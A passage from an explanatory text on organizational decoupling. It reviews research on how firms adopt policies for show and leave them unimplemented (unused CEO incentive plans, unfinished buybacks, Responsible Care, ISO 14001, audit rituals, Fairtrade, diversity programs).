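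An organization can use several strategies at once. The hotel chain might obey the law in one country, hide its water use in another and lobby for weaker rules in both. Some cases are hard to classify. Brunsson's Runtown council was balancing the demands of many groups, but supporters of the new school, who got only talk, might have called this balancing concealment.

### When does an organization resist?

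Oliver proposed ten predictors, in five groups, of how an organization will respond. She used "resistance" to mean a move away from acquiescence and toward the more active strategies.

| Group | Predictor | Resistance is more likely when | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: why do outsiders want this? | Legitimacy | Conforming would do little for the organization's standing | It has less to gain by giving way. |
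| | Efficiency | Conforming would bring little economic benefit | It would bear a cost without a return. |
| Constituents: who is asking? | Multiplicity | Many groups make conflicting demands | Pleasing one group means disappointing another. |
| | Dependence | The organization depends little on those who are asking | They can do little harm by withdrawing support. |
| Content: what do they ask for? | Consistency | The demand clashes with the organization's goals | Conforming would work against what it is trying to do. |
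| | Constraint | The demand removes control over important decisions | Organizations want to keep their freedom to act. |
| Control: how do they apply pressure? | Coercion | Legal enforcement is weak | Refusal carries little risk of punishment. |
| | Diffusion | Few other organizations have conformed | The practice does not yet seem normal or obligatory. |
| Context: what are the surroundings? | Uncertainty | The future looks predictable | The organization feels less need for the protection that conforming offers. |
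| | Interconnectedness | The organization has few ties to others in its field | Norms spread less easily, and others can't readily act together against it. |

Oliver reasoned that an organization that can't foresee its future will look for safety, and may conform, bargain or hide to get it. Open defiance suits an organization that feels sure of its position.

Suppose a mid-sized company packs frozen fish, and a conservation group wants it to buy only from boats with cameras on board. The company sells under supermarkets' own labels, so few shoppers know its name and a camera policy would do little for its standing. Boats with cameras charge more, and no customer has offered to pay the difference. The crews hate the idea, and the supermarkets want low prices. Each of these conditions would lead Oliver to predict that the company will resist.

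The company depends partly on two supermarkets that support the campaign. It wants there to be fish in twenty years, but it also wants cheap fish now. The new rule would take away its freedom to buy from whichever boat comes in, which it values highly. No law requires cameras, but the government has threatened to pass one, and about half of the company's competitors have already agreed to use cameras. Catches and prices are unpredictable. The company occasionally meets its competitors at a trade association.

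The company is unlikely to simply acquiesce because it has too little to gain. But its uncertain prospects and partial dependence on the supermarkets make defiance or manipulation risky, which leaves compromise and avoidance. Oliver associated compromise with high dependence and a demand that leaves some room for discretion. Here dependence is moderate and the demand is strict, so avoidance is the predicted response. If nobody checks the boats, the company will probably announce a camera policy and go on buying as before. Compromise would become more likely if the two supermarkets bought nearly all its fish and the campaigners would settle for cameras on the larger boats.

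This last step takes judgment, because Oliver didn't say how much weight each predictor should have when they predict different responses. That also makes the scheme hard to test as a whole.

### Do the predictors hold up?

Several early tests concerned employers in the United States under growing pressure to help staff combine work with family life. Goodstein (1994), in *Institutional Pressures and Strategic Responsiveness*, used all five groups of predictors to explain how involved employers became. He found that both institutional factors and technical ones, which concern getting the work done, mattered. Ingram and Simons (1995), in *Institutional and Resource Dependence Determinants of Responsiveness to Work–Family Issues*, repeated and extended his analysis with data from the National Organizations Study, a survey of American workplaces, and also found that both mattered.

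The evidence for individual predictors is more mixed. Milliken, Martins and Morgan (1998), in *Explaining organizational responsiveness to work-family issues*, found that the percentage of women a company employed explained no additional variation in its response. The percentage might have been expected to matter because, while women do most of the child care, a company with many women on its staff probably depends more on people who want family benefits. The researchers did find significant differences between industries. This fits Oliver's idea that practices spread among similar organizations, although industries also differ in many other ways, including working hours and profits.

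We can learn little about decoupling from these studies. Milliken and colleagues, for example, measured how far companies had adopted family policies. By that measure, a company that offers parental leave and lets people take it counts the same as one that offers it but whose managers punish anyone who asks. In Oliver's terms, the first company is complying and the second is concealing.

*From Resistance to Opportunity-Seeking* (2014) surveyed 400 fashion companies in the five Nordic countries and included a response Oliver had left out, treating social pressure as a chance to gain business. Its results support only part of the multiplicity predictor. Companies' responses were affected by conflicting pressures within a group of outsiders, but not by conflicts between groups. For example, disagreement among customers would matter more than disagreement between customers and regulators. However,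 the companies described their own behavior, and a company that conceals things from the public may not admit it in a questionnaire.

### Gaps that nobody at the top chose

Oliver mostly wrote as if an organization chooses its response, with habit as the main exception. In a large company, it may be unclear who chooses. Delmas and Toffel (2008), in *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, proposed that facilities prioritize different outside pressures because different corporate departments influence those facilities. Managers at a factory whose head office has a powerful legal department might worry most about regulators, while managers at a similar factory elsewhere worry about customers.

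Crilly and colleagues went further and asked whether anyone had decided on the response at all. They grouped their 17 multinationals into pairs and threes, matched by industry, size and geographic spread. Each group had at least one firm that carried out its social responsibility policies consistently and at least one that did so less well. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders, most of them from campaign groups, communities and similar bodies. They examined four conditions:

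- Could firms in the industry hide a failure to act? The researchers compared the scores outsiders gave to firms with those of a rating agency that had better information. In banking and food, outsiders were consistently too generous.
- Did outsiders agree about what firms in the industry owed to society?
- Did a firm's managers see social responsibility as a business opportunity, or mainly as a way to reduce risk? Each executive divided ten points among four possible reasons for it.
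- Did the managers agree with each other about the firm's responsibilities?

They analyzed the answers with fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. They scored each firm from 0 to 1 for how fully it met each condition, then looked for combinations of conditions that went with the same outcome. The method works with small samples and allows for a condition that matters only in combination with others.

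Two combinations, the "faking it" and "muddling through" described earlier, went with decoupling. Firms that were faking it could hide inaction, saw little to gain from acting, and had managers who disagreed about the firm's responsibilities. Three firms fitted this pattern, which the researchers called evasive decoupling. The evidence that they meant to evade comes from the interviews, not the scores. Some of it is accusations by critics, who may be wrong about motives, but executives also made admissions. An executive at a food company, called Consumption in the study, said the company had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its internal behavior. In all three firms, the social responsibility staff worked in communications or corporate relations.

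Muddling through, which the researchers called emergent decoupling, occurred even where firms could not easily hide what they were doing. Three other firms fitted this pattern, and the researchers found little sign that their headquarters meant to deceive anyone. One was a technology firm, and an environmental campaigner who had visited its Chinese factories thought that its head office did not know enough about conditions there. At another firm, a regional head withdrew a project with an education ministry, citing a lack of local acceptance. He presumably acted deliberately, but "emergent" means only that the firm's leaders had not intended the result.

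Comparing matched firms shows which conditions may have affected whether they carried out their policies. Consumption and another food company, Edible, had the same scores on three of the four conditions, but Edible's managers saw business opportunities in social responsibility, such as learning from suppliers and attracting good staff. Edible carried out its policies, which fits Oliver's prediction about economic benefit. Two high-tech firms, Smart and Silicon, both faced outsiders who disagreed with one another. Smart's managers agreed about the firm's responsibilities and carried out its policies, while Silicon's managers disagreed and largely did not. The comparison isn't perfect, because Smart's managers also saw somewhat more opportunity, but it suggests that conflicting demands need not lead to decoupling if managers can agree among themselves.

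Agreement among managers doesn't always help. Managers at a mining or oil company called Resource agreed on a narrow view of the firm's duties and spent little on its policies. Activists had campaigned prominently against the company, and Crilly and colleagues tentatively suggested that having a common enemy had united the managers. The researchers also warned that aggressive campaigns could lead executives to think mainly about reducing risk, which they would do by obeying the letter of the law and spending money on politics.

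The evidence for each route to decoupling comes from three firms, and the two routes together account for only part of the decoupling in the sample (a coverage score of 0.58, where 1 would mean all of it). The researchers acknowledged that they would need experiments or data over time to show that these conditions cause decoupling. If the conditions do cause it, closer inspection might deter a company that is faking, while one that is muddling through may benefit more from clear, consistent demands and from training for the middle managers who have to carry out the policy.

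### Carrying out some demands in full

An organization facing rival demands can also adopt some of the practices each side wants, carry those out properly and leave out the rest. Pache and Santos (2013), in *Inside the Hybrid Organization*, called this selective coupling. They studied French businesses that hire long-term unemployed people for two years, train them, and sell what they produce. The state and social partners expect these businesses to behave like welfare organizations, while customers, who provide about 80 percent of revenue on average, expect them to behave like companies.

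Pache and Santos chose four of these enterprises that had tried to expand across France, two in recycling and two in temporary work. In each pair, a social organization had founded one and a multinational company had founded the other. They spent two to five days at each enterprise and recorded 62 interviews, 91 hours in all.

The enterprises generally took some practices whole from the welfare side and others whole from the business side, rather than pretending to follow one side's practices or watering practices down until both sides could tolerate them. For example, a recycling enterprise might set its prices exactly as a commercial competitor would and also give every trainee full support from a social worker. In a working-paper version of the study, Pache and Santos argued that decoupling is hard to keep up when demands conflict permanently, because outsiders have years to discover it.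 They also thought earlier researchers had missed this mixing of intact practices because they studied one practice at a time.

Enterprises from the social sector already had people's trust and borrowed freely from both social and commercial practices. Perhaps unexpectedly, those with corporate founders adopted mostly social practices, because they had to prove themselves. Four enterprises in one French field are too few to show how common selective coupling is, but Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015), in *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, also found it in a survey of 70 social enterprises. One type of enterprise used it along with other methods, such as defiance and innovation, while the other type put one side's demands first.

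A recycling enterprise that pays no sales bonuses is decoupled only if it has said that it pays them. Someone who checks only for bonuses and finds none could therefore mistake selective coupling for decoupling.

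## How do researchers show that a policy exists only on paper?

An organization that adopts a policy to gain legitimacy usually announces it, but has little reason to disclose that it never carried the policy out. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, thought that few researchers had studied decoupling directly, perhaps because it is hard to observe in large numbers of organizations. Most of the evidence came from case studies, which can show how decoupling works but not which organizations are most prone to it. Researchers with large samples had mostly counted adoptions and assumed that organizations followed the policies they adopted.

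Researchers can look for a policy that leaves two records, one of what the organization announced and one of what it did. The second record often exists because someone outside the organization requires it. For example, American companies report their chief executives' pay to shareholders, and American factories report their toxic emissions to the government. Questionnaires are not much help because, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out, organizations that decouple will try to control any scrutiny they can't avoid.

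### Incentive plans that nobody used

In the 1980s, large investors pressed American companies to make managers more accountable to shareholders. Many companies responded by adopting long-term incentive plans, which give a chief executive shares or cash if the company meets set targets, typically over three to six years. A plan doesn't change anyone's pay until the company grants awards under it, so a company can have one for years while its chief executive earns the same salary regardless of profits.

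In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) examined 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that many had adopted such plans but used them little or not at all. In their 2001 article, they reported that companies granted nothing under 54 percent of plans.

Unused plans were especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had performed poorly. Chief executives generally prefer less risky pay, and a powerful one is better able to get it. A company with poor results presumably has more need to reassure investors, and its chief executive has more to lose if pay depends on results. Westphal and Zajac also found that early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later ones may have adopted them to gain legitimacy. This fits the idea that organizations copy a practice once it looks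 normal.

### Did shareholders notice?

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, asked what companies gained from plans they didn't use. They collected data on 408 large and medium-sized US companies from 1982 to 1992 and found 197 plans adopted between 1985 and 1991. Companies made grants under 95 of these and none under the other 102.

For each plan, the researchers calculated the excess return on the company's shares, which is the return around the day the company mailed the announcement minus the return expected from shares of similar risk. They also checked whether the company had justified the plan as a way to align its managers' interests with those of shareholders. About half of the companies had.

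| Average excess return | Plans the company used | Plans it did not use |
|---|---|---|
| All plans, over two days | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Plans justified by shareholders' interests, over two days | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Plans without that justification, over two days | 1.44% | 1.37% |
| All plans, over about 13 months | 1.59% | 1.96% |

Share prices rose by about 2 percent whether or not the company used its plan, and the right justification seemed to matter more than the grants. The gains lasted for at least a year, even though careful investors could have noticed that the grants were missing. Companies normally announced a plan and its first grants in the same document.

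This doesn't prove that all the investors were fooled. Westphal and Zajac pointed out that investors have to guess how other investors will react. Someone who suspects that a plan is empty can still make money by buying the shares if other investors welcome the announcement.

They also looked at whether the plans made other reforms less likely. Investors wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and chair of the board, since the board is supposed to supervise the chief executive. Companies that had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs in a given year, compared with companies that had adopted no plan. (The coefficient was −0.825 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.44.)

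This is some of the better evidence for Brunsson's claim that a decision can reduce the pressure for action. But companies that used their plans were also less likely to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, with odds of about a third, so the announcement may have mattered more than whether the plan was used. A chief executive who can prevent an incentive plan from being used may also be powerful enough to remain chair. Westphal and Zajac allowed for the board's earlier power over the chief executive, but their measures probably don't capture all of it.

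### Buybacks that companies did not carry out

The third study, from 2001, was about share repurchase programs, or buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. Investors tend to like buybacks because they pay out cash that managers might otherwise spend on perks or unwise acquisitions. The board approves the number of shares the company may buy but doesn't set exact dates, so a company can announce a large program and buy few shares or none.

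Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 share buyback programs, up from 148 in the previous five years. They measured implementation by dividing the number of shares a company bought in a year by the number it could still buy under its plan. The average was 0.09, equivalent to buying 90,000 shares when the plan allowed another million.

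They measured a chief executive's power over the board with an index made from four facts:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- how much of the board had joined after the chief executive took office
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how many shares the directors owned, since directors with large holdings have more votes and more reason to protect shareholders

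Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out slightly less of their buybacks. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index of chief executive power was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the share of available stock that a company bought back each year.

Ties to other companies mattered more. A director who sits on two boards can tell one what happened at the other. Suppose one company shares directors with firms that bought back every share they had said they would, and another shares directors with firms that announced buybacks but bought nothing. The estimates imply that the second company would buy back about 2 percentage points less of its available shares each year, a fairly large difference when the average is 9 percent. The gap would be about 3.5 points with a chief executive whose power was one standard deviation above average.

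Companies also bought back less stock if they had left their own incentive plans unused, or if they shared directors with companies that had done so. Westphal and Zajac concluded that companies learn from experience that they can adopt a policy without carrying it out, and apply the lesson to other policies. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe what directors told each other. Boards that tolerate unused policies may recruit directors from similar boards, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

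The results held after the researchers controlled for cash flow, debt, other measures of financial health, and share returns, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the unfinished buybacks. Companies with more cash flow per share actually bought slightly less. Some programs must have stalled because of a lawsuit or a price war, but there is no obvious reason why such events would be more common at companies with powerful chief executives.

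A stronger objection is that a buyback program is closer to permission than to a promise, so a company that buys few shares has broken no rule. But investors treated these announcements as good news, and the programs let managers look committed to shareholders while keeping the cash.

### A chemical industry program without penalties

The US chemical industry made broader promises in its Responsible Care program. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started the program in 1989, after a decade in which the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. One reason for the decline was the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices.

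Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. This kept a large paint factory, for example, from looking worse merely because of its size or product.

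Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the program, as were companies in dirtier lines of business. Larger companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to join, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Once the program began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did, during a period when the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half.

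But this finding does not show that members ignored the codes, because King and Lenox measured pollution, not compliance. The codes told companies what to do without saying how much pollution they should prevent. One code required continuing reductions in waste, which a company could achieve by using less paper in its offices. Researchers cannot tell from emissions data whether a member ignored the codes (policy–practice decoupling) or followed them faithfully to little effect (means–ends decoupling).

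### What if the worst performers join?

Economists call it adverse selection when a program attracts the participants its organizers least want. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this among the main difficulties of self-regulation, along with companies that shirk and companies that benefit from others' efforts. A heavy polluter may join a program like Responsible Care because membership makes it look like other companies.

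Adverse selection also makes it hard to tell whether a program works. In this invented example, only the dirtier plants in an industry join the program. The figures are tonnes of emissions per plant each year.

| | Three years before the program | When the program starts | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that join | 110 | 100 | 70 |
| Plants that stay out | 50 | 40 | 30 |

A researcher who looks only at the last column will find that members pollute more than twice as much as non-members, and may conclude that the program is harmful. If the program had worked even better and cut members' pollution to 30 tonnes, the same researcher would find no difference and might call the program useless.

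Following the same plants over time gives a different answer. Before the program, emissions fell by 10 tonnes per plant in both groups over three years. Afterwards, they fell by 30 tonnes per plant among members and 10 among non-members. If members would otherwise have continued at their old pace, the program prevented 20 tonnes of emissions per plant.

Dirty plants may improve even without a program, because they haven't yet made the cheap and easy changes or because they only looked dirty after an accident that is unlikely to happen again. King and Lenox found that poor performers tended to improve faster the following year. A program full of such plants could look effective even if it did nothing, so researchers also have to account for how dirty each plant was at the start.

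King and Lenox compared companies' rates of improvement and allowed for each company's starting point. They also used a method called fixed effects, which here compares a company's rate of improvement while it is a member with its rate while it is not. This removes the influence of anything about the company that stays the same, such as old buildings or a careless owner. With this method, the members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant.

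The fixed-effects result is weak evidence in the program's favor, because only companies that joined or left during the period contribute to it, and there were few of them (membership grew from 130 to 160 companies between 1990 and 1996). King and Lenox therefore advised caution about claiming that the program made members worse, but they were more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster than other companies.

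They also compared the years before and after the program began. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster. One possible explanation is that the program shifted public attention to non-members, which then cleaned up. In that case the program did some good, but the non-members' improvement would make it look less effective in a comparison between the two groups.

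The researchers also raised the possibility that members reported their emissions more honestly or more accurately than other companies did, which would make members look dirtier than they really were compared with those companies. Even following the same companies might not rule this out.

### Good and bad users of the same certificate

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems, the procedures an organization uses to track and reduce its effects on the environment. An outside auditor, rather than the company itself, can certify that a plant meets the standard, but the certificate doesn't show how much the plant pollutes.

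*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified plants and examined how well the certified plants had implemented the standard. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), poor implementers were those that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

| Certified plants | Environmental performance compared with uncertified plants |
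|---|---|
| All | No significant difference |
| Those that implemented the standard badly | No significant difference |
| Those that implemented it well | Better |

A researcher who knew only which plants had certificates would have compared averages and concluded that the standard does nothing, even though one group of certified plants did better than uncertified ones. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of that group's advantage came from the standard, because a well-run plant may be good both at following procedures and at preventing pollution. Aravind and Christmann concluded only that a certificate may not accurately signal superior environmental performance.

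Companies seem to partly choose how well they implement such standards. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that their compliance depended on their own abilities, what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected from customers.

Later evidence on the standard is more favorable. Among 583 listed companies in 46 countries between 2009 and 2018, adopting ISO 14001 contributed to lower carbon emissions relative to company size. Both results could be right, because adoption may help on average if enough companies take the standard seriously, even if some do little more than collect the certificate.

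### Motives and later changes

Company records can show that a chief executive received nothing under an incentive plan, but not what the directors were thinking when they approved it. They may have wanted to placate investors, or they may have meant to use the plan and then lost the one director who cared about it. Westphal and Zajac inferred self-interest because unused plans were more common at companies with powerful chief executives. This inference is reasonable for companies in general, since forgetting a plan should not depend much on who controls the board, but it doesn't establish the motives of any particular company. Interviews like those of Crilly and colleagues can give better evidence of motives, though only for a small number of firms.

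It is also hard to know how long to wait before concluding that a policy exists only on paper. Westphal and Zajac looked for grants under the incentive plans up to the end of their study and found that every company that made grants had done so when it adopted its plan. No company began using its plan later, although the researchers could follow plans from 1991 for only about a year. They tracked buybacks for up to five years after each announcement and got similar results when they looked at only the first two or three.

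Responsible Care changed after the period that King and Lenox studied. By 2002, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modernized management system and added a mandatory security program that outsiders verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King said that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox, which had found that the program wasn't working, directly helped the program achieve its promise. The study's emissions data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether members later began to clean up faster than other companies.

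## What happens when nobody can observe the outcome?

King and Lenox could judge the chemical industry's program because American factories had to report their toxic emissions. Many policies have goals that are much harder to count, such as good teaching or a fair deal for farmers. Inspectors can still check whether an organization follows its procedures, so its compliance may improve a great deal while nobody knows whether it is any closer to the policy's goal.

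### More checking, different gaps

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell traced the rise of means–ends decoupling to the growing influence of management science and to outsiders' demands for accountability and transparency. These demands covered more and more subjects, from protecting nature to employee morale. They make it harder to keep a policy that nobody carries out, but an organization that meets them may still not know what would achieve its goal.

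A charity might promise to make teenagers more confident. If its funders only want to see a written plan, the charity can write one and ignore it. If they want proof, it will run the planned sessions and count how many teenagers attend. Attendance is easy to document, but it doesn't show that anyone became more confident.

Bromley and Powell named three side effects of trying to monitor and evaluate such work. Organizations become more complex inside, go through one reform after another, and often divert resources from their core goals. The charity might hire someone to design a questionnaire about confidence, using money that could have paid for a youth worker. The answers would be hard to interpret, so the next year it would introduce a new questionnaire, and perhaps a committee to approve it. No result could prove that the latest version was good enough, so there would always be a case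 for another.

Bromley and Powell based their argument on a review of existing research rather than a count of such gaps over time. Counting them would be difficult because they are most likely where results are hardest to see.

### Auditing the system instead of the work

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. He thought people expected more of audits than auditors could deliver. He described how auditors who couldn't observe the results of an organization's work increasingly examined its internal controls instead, the procedures by which it checks itself. For example, an auditor who can't judge whether a university teaches well can confirm that its committee on teaching quality met and kept minutes.

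In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power called audits "rituals of verification." An audit can be a ritual even if the auditor is honest and thorough, because it verifies the system of control rather than the work itself. Organizations also adapt to being audited by formalizing their work so that it leaves records an auditor can check. Power argued that audits impose values of their own and often have unintended harmful effects. For example, a lecturer who spends an afternoon documenting a seminar has less time to prepare the next one.

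Meyer and Rowan expected organizations with uncertain results to keep inspectors away. Power's account suggests that such organizations can also tolerate a lot of inspection, as long as the inspectors look at procedures.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) returns to three weaknesses that critics had found in *The Audit Society*. The book concentrated on the United Kingdom, lacked a theory of how the effects of auditing persist and change, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. Cases chosen this way can show how audits turn into rituals, but not how often they do.

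### Why opaque fields get rigid rules

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, went further than Bromley and Powell, arguing that in opaque fields, making people follow a policy can get in the way of its goal. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, which let producers who meet certain social and environmental requirements put a label on their goods. Shoppers rely on the label because they can't tell from a chocolate bar how the cocoa pickers were treated.

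Wijen gave three reasons why such a field is opaque. The first is causal complexity. A cocoa farmer's income, the local school, the soil and the world price all affect one another, so it is hard to predict what a single change will do. The second is the variety of practices. Farms work in many different ways, and a farmer who learns from the neighbors may copy the wrong practices. The third is that outsiders often cannot see what people do, because the farms are remote and the beans look the same however they are grown.

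As a result, farmers may fail to comply because they overlook an issue, because they don't know what to do about it, or because they would rather save the money and can get away with it. Standard setters have an answer to each problem:

- They write detailed rules that apply to everyone, since a phrase like "promoting social equity" gives a farmer no direction.
- They offer rewards, such as a higher price, and back them with inspections and the threat of losing the label.
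- They teach every farmer the same "best practices", which also tells inspectors what to look for.

Wijen proposes that the more opaque a field is, the less likely people are to comply without these measures, and the less likely a standard that concentrates on compliance is to achieve its goals. Where problems are interconnected, a rule that solves one can create another. Farms often face different circumstances, so a practice that suits one may harm another. Detailed rules can also forbid a better method that the standard setters never thought of.

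He argued that the remedies for the two gaps conflict, not that organizations must always have one gap or the other. Strict rules reduce the gap between policy and practice but may widen the gap between practice and goal, while flexible rules do the reverse. He expected less conflict in transparent fields such as athletics, where officials can test strictly for drugs without making the competition less fair.

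### The case of Fairtrade

Fairtrade International, which sets standards for products such as cocoa and coffee, says it wants to help disadvantaged producers combat poverty. It bans child labor and accredits small farmers only if they have formed cooperatives, which should give them more bargaining power.

Wijen drew on a 2012 investigation by the Forum of African Investigative Reporters that was highly critical of Fairtrade. Many small farmers told the reporters that enforcing the ban on child labor could reduce a family's income and make its children less likely to go to school. The reporters also alleged that Fairtrade's insistence on cooperatives had worsened exploitation by traditional cocoa bosses. If these claims were right, a farmer who followed both rules could end up poorer.

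This shows how a sensible rule might backfire, but not that Fairtrade did more harm than good. The farmers had an interest in keeping their children's labor, and Wijen's article, which is theoretical, cites no figures on incomes or school attendance before and after the ban. Some of the evidence on ISO 14001 also fits his theory poorly, because plants that implemented that standard well performed better environmentally than uncertified ones. Perhaps ISO 14001 causes less conflict because it requires a management system but lets each plant choose its own methods.

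Wijen proposed three ways to reduce the conflict. The first is to predict a rule's side effects with simulations or scenarios. In a very poor region, this might lead a standard setter to replace the ban with limits on children's hours and tasks, and to require employers to provide a set amount and quality of schooling. But such a rule would be harder to enforce. An inspector who sees a ten-year-old picking cocoa can report a breach of the ban immediately, but would have to know what the child did all week to enforce a limit on hours.

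Standard setters can also try to get producers to adopt the goal as their own by selecting applicants who share it, training them regularly and setting up clubs where farmers learn from each other. Producers who care about the goal need fewer rules and can safely use their own methods. Wijen admitted that it would be naïve to expect purely self-interested producers to come to share the goal. Careful selection may also exclude the farms whose workers most need protection.

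Wijen's last proposal is to keep a few core principles for everyone and add "niche" versions for particular settings. For example, small fisheries in developing countries that have little data need a different standard from the large ones that the Marine Stewardship Council certifies. Somebody has to decide which version applies to whom, and producers will want the easiest. Wijen noted that standard setters use uniform rules partly to keep producers from avoiding stricter requirements in this way.

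He concluded that these remedies can reduce the conflict but that no standard in a highly opaque field can fully achieve its goals. Few policies in any field fully achieve their goals, so this conclusion is less damning than it sounds.

### Which diversity programs changed who became a manager?

U.S. employers have adopted many programs meant to bring more women and minorities into management. They use these programs to defend themselves in court, and courts often accept them as good-faith efforts. An employer can count its managers, but it can't tell from its own figures which program, if any, made a difference.

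Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested seven programs using data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years per workplace. They took the race and sex of each workplace's managers from annual reports to the federal government, and surveyed the employers about when they had adopted or dropped each program. They used fixed effects to compare each workplace with itself over time, and controlled for national trends and for changes in factors such as its size and recruitment methods.

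The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed when a workplace had the program. "No clear change" means the result was not statistically significant. The percentages for networking and mentoring are calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Program | Workplaces that had it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan (yearly review with goals and timetables) | 63% | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
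| Diversity committee or task force | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | 39% | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | 19% | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programs | 19% | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | 11% | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

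The first three programs in the table, which made somebody responsible for results, had the broadest effects, but even these were small in absolute terms. At the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, the committee raised black women's share of management from 1.4 to an estimated 1.8 percent.

Diversity training was the most popular program that the government didn't require, and it kept spreading even though, on average, it did not clearly help any of the three groups. Dobbin and Kalev (2018), in *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work?*, reported that 65 percent of large firms offered it by 2005, although hundreds of studies going back to the 1930s suggested that anti-bias training does not reduce bias or change the workplace.

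Most of these employers seem to have carried out the training, so this was probably means–ends decoupling rather than a failure to implement the policy. Kalev and her colleagues counted a training program as defunct if an employer held no training for three years. Of the workplaces that trained managers, 70 percent made the training compulsory, and 98 percent of the programs used live trainers. The evidence is weaker for the other programs, because the researchers knew only whether a program existed. A mentoring program that never matched anyone with a mentor would have counted the same as an active one.

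Prejudice may help keep women out of management, but a course about prejudice won't necessarily get them in. The 2006 article makes the same point with malaria, since knowing its cause is different from knowing how to treat it. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Diversity Training Doesn't Work*, Kalev said that people assume the solution to inequality is "just to reverse the cause".

The study was observational, and a workplace may have set up a committee in the same year its leaders became serious about diversity for some other reason. Kalev and colleagues tried to rule this out by allowing for unobserved events in the two or three years before adoption, and by comparing only workplaces that adopted a given program at some point. The results hardly changed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new managers reached senior jobs, because the government's form put everyone above first-line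 supervisor in a single category.

### Can ritual compliance pay off later?

One possible defense of ritual compliance is that it leaves behind records and skills that become useful later. The diversity study offers some support for the claim about records. Employers filled in the government's forms every year, and researchers eventually used them to find out which programs worked. They could do so because the forms recorded who held which jobs, whereas training certificates would have shown only that managers attended.

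Power later took a more favorable view of record-keeping than his book's reputation might suggest. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he developed a model of how audit trails spread through organizations and concluded that accounting and auditing do not inherently undermine what an organization values and may even add to it.

The part about skills has less evidence behind it. Wijen cited earlier reviews, including Bromley and Powell's, for the view that policies adopted only on paper tend to be put into practice over time, and he thought regular exposure to a policy's goals helps people take them seriously. This mainly concerns the gap between policy and practice, which staff can close by becoming very good at a procedure that doesn't work.

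If diversity training slowly built useful skills, its effects should have appeared after a delay. Kalev and colleagues got the same results whether they measured the outcome one, two, three or four years later, and they found no sign that the programs worked better in the 1990s than in the 1970s. They could still have missed a benefit that took much longer to appear.

They did find that training had a better effect on white women's share of management at workplaces that had also made somebody responsible for diversity. An employer with an ineffective training program might therefore get some use from it later by making a person or committee responsible for changing who gets promoted. But the employer could have set up the committee without the training. Training can be expensive, while a committee needs no extra staff or outside consultants.

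## Can empty promises come to bind those who made them?

An organization that adopts a policy for show may later find the policy hard to ignore. Suppose a furniture company announces that it will stop buying wood from ancient forests, mainly because a rival has said the same, and then changes nothing about its purchasing. The announcement could still constrain the company later:

- Critics can quote it. Campaigners no longer have to persuade the company that ancient forests matter, only to show that it is breaking its word.
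- Employees may come to believe it. Some will have joined the company because of it, and others will feel uncomfortable when friends ask about the wood.
- The company may give someone the job of reporting on the policy each year, and that person will have reason to ask where the wood comes from.
- Dropping the policy would be embarrassing, because it would draw attention to the fact that the company never followed it.

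A promise can come to bind an organization even if its directors didn't mean it. But this requires somebody to remember the promise and care about it, and the directors can hope that nobody will.

### Talk that runs ahead of action

The communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen coined the term "aspirational talk" in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). They argued that a gap between what a company says about its social responsibility and what it does can stimulate improvement, and so is not necessarily bad.

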